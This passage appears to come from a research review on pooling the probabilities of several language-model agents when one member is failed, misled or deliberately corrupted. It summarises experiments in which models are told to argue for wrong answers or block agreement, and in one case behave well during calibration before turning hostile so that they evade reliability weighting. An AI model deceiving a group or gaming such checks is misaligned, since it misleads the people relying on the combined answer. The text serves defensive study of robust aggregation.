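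Murphy compared the two pools directly, using an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps and keeps a written summary of the evidence along with its current probability. Murphy ran the agent five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and withholding the prediction-market prices it normally sees. Averaging more runs improved the forecasts, and averaging log odds worked slightly better than averaging probabilities.

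Murphy also tried a rule that can shrink the pooled log odds towards zero when the runs disagree. When Murphy tuned it on the data, the best setting was no shrinkage, which makes the rule identical to the log-linear pool. Shrinkage would have greatly helped Douven's models, whose pooled forecasts were much too confident, but this agent's forecasts apparently didn't have that problem.

The system also clips the agent's submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so one run out of five can contribute at most 0.78 to the pooled log odds in either direction. The log-linear pool did well here, but under conditions that rule out its worst failures.

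### One failed or misled forecaster

Most of these studies provide little evidence about the effect of a single bad agent, because the weak forecasters are mixed in with the others and none of them reacts to the pooling rule. In Douven's study, removing the five local models changed the linear pool's score on the 94 later questions only from 0.313 to 0.312. But this result is weak evidence of how much one bad member harms a pool, because the remaining ten models were no better than chance either.

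Technical failures are a more natural test. In early experiments with another model, Kimi K2.5, Murphy tested the agent without the written summary. It submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its runs on prediction-market questions, and the system recorded a forecast of 50% for each failed run. Murphy left these results out of the main comparison because they reflected both the quality of the forecasts and the failures to submit one.

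A failed run recorded as 50% affects the pool in the same way as an agent that has no information and reports 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the linear pool falls from 95% to 86% and the log-linear pool falls to 91%. Leaving out runs known to have failed avoids both drops.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closest to deliberately corrupting one model. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model wagers on its own forecast, and the wagers become the pooling weights. A small network attached to each model learns from past payouts to wager more when the model is likely to do better than the others.

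The first comparison of the pools gave no model extra information and used two sets of general exam and science questions and one set of medical questions. On all three, log-linear pooling had a lower calibration error and a smaller gap between its Brier score and that of the best model on each question. The answer to which it gave the highest probability was correct slightly more often on the two general sets and slightly less often on the medical one.

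They then used PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For each question, one randomly chosen model received the abstract of a relevant paper. In a second version, another model also received an irrelevant abstract, drawn at random from other questions:

| Abstracts given to the models | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, log-linear | Calibration error, linear | Calibration error, log-linear |
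|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant | 82.1% | 81.6% | 11.6 points | 7.5 points |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | 81.2% | 78.8% | 11.9 points | 4.1 points |

The irrelevant abstract lowered the linear pool's accuracy by about one percentage point and the log-linear pool's by almost three. The log-linear pool was still much better calibrated, and its calibration error fell. The error could have fallen if the pool had been underconfident at first, because lower accuracy would then bring its success rate closer to its stated confidence.

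The Brier score combines both effects. With only the relevant abstract, the gap to the best model was 0.161 for log-linear pooling and 0.170 for linear pooling. With the irrelevant abstract added, the gaps were 0.203 and 0.201, and the difference between the two methods was within the variation between training runs. One misled model thus removed log-linear pooling's advantage on this measure.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the learned weights matter more than the choice of pool. The weights probably also limited the damage from the irrelevant abstract, since a model's network can learn to wager less when the abstract doesn't fit the question. With equal weights, the irrelevant abstract lowered the linear pool's accuracy from 76.5% to 74.6%, about twice the loss with learned weights. The misled model also wasn't an adversary, which would push towards the wrong answer every time; a random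 abstract may make a model more confident in a wrong answer on one question and less confident on the next.

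## Experiments with one unreliable member in a group of language models

The irrelevant abstract in Luo and colleagues' study could cause a model to answer some questions wrongly, without giving it a reason to mislead the other models. Other researchers have instructed a member of a group to argue for wrong answers throughout, but their experiments rarely combine probabilities. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) lists the usual methods of combining answers: a majority vote, a vote weighted by each member's reliability, choosing the answer most similar to the rest, and having a coordinating model write the final answer. None of these is a linear or log-linear pool of stated beliefs, although the two voting methods are closely related to such pools.

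### Weighting members by their record

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three language models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano) discuss questions for three rounds. In some trials, they made one or two of the models argue persistently for wrong answers. Each model first proposes an answer. In later rounds it can propose an answer again, challenge another model's answer or concede to it. The method uses only which answer each move supports, not the models' arguments.

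The simplest alternative is a majority vote, which takes the winning answer's share of the vote as its confidence. This share equals the linear pool of the members' beliefs if each member puts 100% on its own answer. A unanimous group therefore has a confidence of 100%, but unanimous groups in the experiments were wrong 18% of the time. The log-linear pool of the same beliefs would be undefined whenever two members disagreed on a yes/no question, because each answer would have a probability of zero from one of them.

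Stan and Napoletano avoid both problems by measuring each member's reliability on labelled examples. If member i's moves support the correct answer a fraction rᵢ of the time, its weight is, in the simplest version,

wᵢ = ln[rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)]

Let vᵢ be 1 if the member answers "yes" and −1 if it answers "no". If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the group's log odds of "yes" are

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

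This is a log-linear combination. If we treat each answer as a report with log odds of 1 or −1 (a probability of 73% or 27%), the formula is the same as for the log-linear pool, except that the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. A member that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this weighting is the best way to decide a yes/no vote if the voters' errors are independent and their reliabilities are known.

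The corrupted members' measured reliability was 0.18 to 0.24, and the genuine members' was 0.55 to 0.66. Suppose one member has a reliability of 0.18 and the other two have 0.65, which gives weights of −1.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The true answer is "yes", but the corrupted member and one genuine member answer "no". A majority vote gives "no". In the weighted sum, the two genuine members' answers cancel out and the corrupted member's "no" adds 1.5 to the log odds of "yes", which gives "yes" a probability of 82%.

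The full method adjusts the reliabilities to fit held-out data and keeps them between 5% and 95%, so a single answer can contribute at most 2.9 to the log odds. It also gives a member's repeated moves less weight than its first. In one discussion of a true claim, two corrupted members made four moves in favour of "false", while the genuine member supported "true" twice and briefly gave in once, supporting "false". The majority vote was "false". The weighted method gave "true" a probability of 89%, and two thirds of the log odds for "true" came from the corrupted members' moves.

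This rule doesn't use stated confidence, so a member can't gain influence by exaggerating it. The rule therefore avoids the log-linear pool's greatest weakness, its sensitivity to extreme reports.

In 4,500 yes/no trials without corrupted members, the method had an expected calibration error of 0.016. The error was 0.160 for a majority vote and above 0.15 for every published rule in the comparison that produced graded confidences. About 25 labelled examples were enough to fit the method. But most of this advantage comes from the labels. When Stan and Napoletano used the same labels to recalibrate the majority vote, its calibration error fell to 0.006.

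### Accuracy with one corrupted member

Recalibration can't help a vote that picks the wrong answer, and here the methods differed much more. The table gives their accuracy on the yes/no claims:

| Method | No corrupted members | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| A separate model reads the answers and decides | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Log odds, same reliability for everyone | 73.0% | 55.5% | 20.5% |
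| Log odds, separate reliabilities | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Log odds, separate error rates for each true answer | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

Adding log odds protected the group only when the method also learned how reliable each member was. When it treated all members as equally reliable, it was slightly less accurate than a majority vote with one corrupted member and much less accurate with two. This comparison is imperfect because the vote counts only first answers, while the log-odds methods count moves from every round. The methods that learned reliability were more accurate with one corrupted member than with none, because knowing that a member is nearly always wrong helps identify the right answer.

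Logistic regression also adds up weighted evidence in log odds and can use negative weights, so it belongs to the same family. Stan and Napoletano did not test a linear pool with the same learned reliabilities, although it could also reverse a bad member's answers. In the example above, such a pool would treat the corrupted member's "no" as an 82% chance of "yes" and average it with the genuine members' 65% and 35%. The result, 61%, is less confident than the log-odds method's 82% but still gives the right answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for learning reliabilities, but it does not show how much the logarithms add.

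The results were less uniform on questions with more than two possible answers. On PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no and maybe, one corrupted member lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 61.9% to 44.2%. The method with separate reliabilities scored 60.8%, and the version with separate error rates scored 74.4%. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the majority vote's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 67.1%, and logistic regression had the highest accuracy, at 81.3%.

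Discussion made the attacks more effective. With one corrupted member, genuine members switched to its side at a rate of 11% on the yes/no claims, 19% on PubMedQA and 3% on MMLU. Stan and Napoletano therefore also applied their methods to the first answers alone, which was more accurate than using the full discussions in 11 of 12 comparisons. With two corrupted members on the yes/no claims, the method with separate reliabilities scored 93.3% on first answers and 73.6% on full discussions. If a member may be corrupted, it would be better to combine the answers before the members talk.

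### When a member's record is misleading

A member that is wrong only some of the time is harder to handle than one that is always wrong. Stan and Napoletano simulated this by reversing a fixed share of one member's moves. The accuracy of the method with separate reliabilities fell from 75.1% to 71.0% when they reversed 20% of the moves, then recovered to 72.2% at 50% and rose to 92.3% at 100%. The majority vote's accuracy fell steadily to 58.1%. As a member's reliability approaches 50%, its weight approaches zero and its answers become useless, whether taken as given or reversed.

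The method also assumes that a member behaves the same way after calibration as during it. Stan and Napoletano tested this with two corrupted members out of three. When both behaved well on the labelled examples and turned hostile afterwards, accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a majority vote, because the method had learned to give them high weights. When they were also hostile on 20% of the labelled examples, accuracy was 45%. Refitting the weights regularly limits how long such an attack can work, but not how much damage it does in the meantime. The earlier guarantees for learned log-linear weights have a similar gap.

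Rotating the corrupted role among the members also defeats the method with separate reliabilities, because every member's record then looks equally bad. In a simulation where two corrupted members were chosen anew for each question and always answered wrong, that method scored 30.4% and a majority vote scored 5.5%. The vote scored slightly higher than the log-odds methods only under weaker attacks, which reversed 20% or 40% of the corrupted members' moves.

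The system also needs labels to determine which side is right. A method that inferred reliability only from how often members agreed scored 66.4% when one of three members was corrupted, but 17.8% when two were, because it mistook the corrupted pair for reliable members.

### Adding log odds after a debate

Stan and Napoletano's method discards the members' stated confidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, instead combined the confidence of two models that debated a question. They tested 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on five question sets. Each model answers alone, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. The system keeps a model's second answer only if the model's confidence, measured in log odds, has risen by more than a learned amount.

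If the two remaining answers agree, the system adds their log odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log odds. Two models that agree at 80% therefore produce a combined confidence of 94%, which would be justified if their evidence were independent. But the models' errors were correlated, so the combined confidence was too high.

Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined log odds by a factor w, fitted on separate data. With two models, w = 1/2 gives the log-linear pool with equal weights, and w = 1 treats their evidence as independent. The fitted value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median, 0.65, turns two reports of 80% into 86% and is equivalent to extremizing with γ = 1.3 in the earlier notation. The average calibration error fell from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the models' token probabilities, and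 from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it.

These results suggest that such pairs need somewhat more confidence than the log-linear pool gives, but they don't show that the log-linear pool is better than the linear one. Elahi and colleagues describe both pools in their review of earlier work, and compare their method with single models, ordinary debates and a weighted vote that also adds log odds. They use an arithmetic mean of confidences only in a simplified version of someone else's debate method, which settles disagreements by a coin flip. The experiments included no deliberately corrupted model, and the system corrected each model's calibration before combining their answers, so an agent that was merely overconfident would have lost most of its extra influence.

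The debate did little to improve how well the combined confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Elahi and colleagues measured this by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system discards its least confident ones. Combining the models' first answers without debate came within 0.1 percentage points of the full method, at the median, for confidence from token probabilities, and within 0.5 points for stated confidence.

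### Do language models average at all?

In the systems above, software combines the answers. The theorems on repeated exchange also assume that agents apply a fixed pooling rule in every round, but models that simply talk to one another don't necessarily follow one.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) studied whether a group of models could agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent tells all the others a number and a reason for it, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

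Even without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents, instructed to prevent agreement, to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They ran each version 25 times. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. A single Byzantine agent could not block the vote, because stopping the game took only six of the nine votes and eight of the agents were honest.

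This experiment tests neither pooling rule. Agents that averaged their numbers would usually fail, since the average is seldom a number that anyone started with. The outcome also differs from what would happen under either rule, where a stubborn agent would gradually pull the others towards its own number. The honest agents could have agreed at once with a little software. Every agent had to send the same message to everyone, so the honest agents all saw the same list of numbers, and any fixed rule for choosing from it would have given them the same result, though not necessarily a valid one.

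*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) directly measured how models change their beliefs. The study used eight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters and 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were uncertain. Dhayalkar inserted an earlier answer, such as 20%, into each model's conversation and then showed the model another participant's estimate. Each number took one of seven values from 5% to 95%, and the other participant's message had one of four wordings. Including controls in which the model saw no other estimate, there were 73,080 exchanges. Dhayalkar calculated each new belief from the probabilities that the model gave to every possible two-digit answer.

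Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new beliefs fell outside the range between the model's earlier answer and the other participant's estimate. Adjusting for drift in the models' answers in the control condition reduced this to between 4% and 38%. When the earlier answer and the estimate were at least 30 percentage points apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the estimate, which corresponds to giving it a negative weight.

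Dhayalkar analyses these updates as probabilities, but the violations would remain if the updates were measured in log odds. On a yes/no question, both pools always give a result between the lowest and highest reports. Log odds rise whenever probability does, so a belief outside that range on one scale is also outside it on the other, and a move away from an agent's estimate is a move away on both.

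Log odds might still describe the remaining updates better. A model that starts at 50%, receives an estimate of 95% and gives both equal weight should end at 72.5% under linear pooling and 81.3% under log-linear pooling. The seven-by-seven grid of measurements contains many such pairs, so someone could fit both rules to it, each with a constant term for drift, and see which predicts the updates more accurately. Dhayalkar doesn't report this comparison. It also couldn't test for vetoes, because no estimate in the grid is more extreme than 5% or 95%.

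Some updates outside the range are reasonable. In the networks that Kayaalp and colleagues studied, agents add their own evidence before they pool, which can move them beyond every belief they have received. A model that appears to have given 5% for "Water expands when it freezes", and then receives an estimate of 20%, should move far above both, since it has learned that the statement is true. But a model that consults the same memory in every round counts one piece of evidence many times. If that memory is wrong, the model resembles the earlier agents that misread their observations, and a group made of copies of one model has no reliable majority to correct the error.

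Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds, then used the measured updates to simulate groups of 10,000 for 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups usually settled on believing false claims. Two of these were the smallest Qwen2.5 models, whose beliefs drifted upwards by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false. The other two were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, whose real groups ended with average beliefs of 73% and 79% in false claims. Real groups of Llama 3.1 8B ended at 14%.

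The group experiments used only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains. Across all 15 myths, the beliefs of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly down on average, so other claims might have produced a different result. All eight models are also much smaller than current frontier models.

Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a belief of 95% in the claim under discussion, whether it was true or false. These stubborn agents moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points, less than they would have under averaging. If the other agents had started at 50% and always moved halfway towards a randomly chosen neighbour, their average would have reached about 85% after 30 rounds. But the stubborn agents did stop the others from agreeing. For Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from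 100% to zero, which resembles the stalled groups in Berdoz and colleagues' game.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, the connectivity of the network explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that the network mattered more to how unsupported claims spread among six different models over five rounds. On Jamshidi's measure of amplification, networks with a few highly connected agents scored 1.45, compared with 1.34 overall. A defence that reduced trust in unreliable agents, checked claims against outside sources and isolated the worst agents cut the share of unsupported claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Jamshidi compared this defence only with no defence and did not compare averaging rules.

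The theorems about linear and log-linear pooling therefore apply when software collects the agents' probabilities and calculates the pool. They are a poor guide to what models will believe after an open conversation, where each model's own drift and even the wording of messages can matter more than the weights the designer intended. In Dhayalkar's simulations, making the other participants sound certain while keeping everything else unchanged lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final average from 76% to 48%.

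### The missing experiment

None of these experiments applies both geometric and arithmetic averaging to the same stated probabilities with exactly one deliberately corrupted agent. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on the same forecasts without corrupting any agent. Stan and Napoletano did corrupt exactly one agent in many trials, but they compared votes and learned weights instead.

Their records may already contain most of the data needed for the comparison. Before each discussion, every model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and 6,900 trials had exactly one corrupted member. Anyone with the records could calculate both pools from these first answers without rerunning the models. The confidences would need some correction first, because the models had instructions to use values below 0.3 for a guess. A "true" with a confidence of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean an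 80% chance that the claim is false.

We can calculate roughly what to expect. The models' average stated confidence was about 83%, although they were right only 73% of the time. If two genuine members give the true answer 83%, the pooled probability of that answer depends on the corrupted member as follows:

| Corrupted member's confidence in the wrong answer | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
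| 83% | 61% | 63% |
| 95% | 57% | 52% |
| 99% | 56% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 55% | 22% |

The comparison would therefore depend on how much confidence the corrupted members expressed, and Stan and Napoletano did not ask them to choose the most damaging confidence. A new experiment should vary the expressed confidence directly. It could collect independent probabilities from about ten models on yes/no questions resolved after the models' training, and then replace one model's reports. The replacement could double the model's original log odds, always report 50%, report 95% or 5% at random, or choose the most damaging report for the pool in use.

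Each version should include easy and hard questions, because the other agents' confidence can determine which pool the bad agent harms more. The researchers should score both pools with and without clipping, and also score the nine other agents alone. They should use both the Brier score and log loss, because the two can rank the pools differently. If the pools chose different answers on 5% of questions, and one pool was right two percentage points more often, about 1,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

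The experiment should also distinguish an agent that misreports to increase its payment from one that misreports to mislead the group. The payment rule in Luo and colleagues' system illustrates the difference. A model that wagers w receives w times the difference between its score and a baseline set by the other models, minus a cost proportional to w². Honest forecasting then maximises its expected payment whatever the others do, and its best wager is proportional to how much it expects to beat the baseline by. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but it can't stop an adversary that is willing to lose money to mislead the group.

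To study repeated exchange, the researchers would give every agent a new piece of evidence in each round and compare free conversation with software that applies either the linear or the log-linear pool. The bad agent could repeat one false report in some runs and misread its evidence in others. This would test the predicted learning rates and whether conversation has benefits that make up for its tendency to spread one member's errors.
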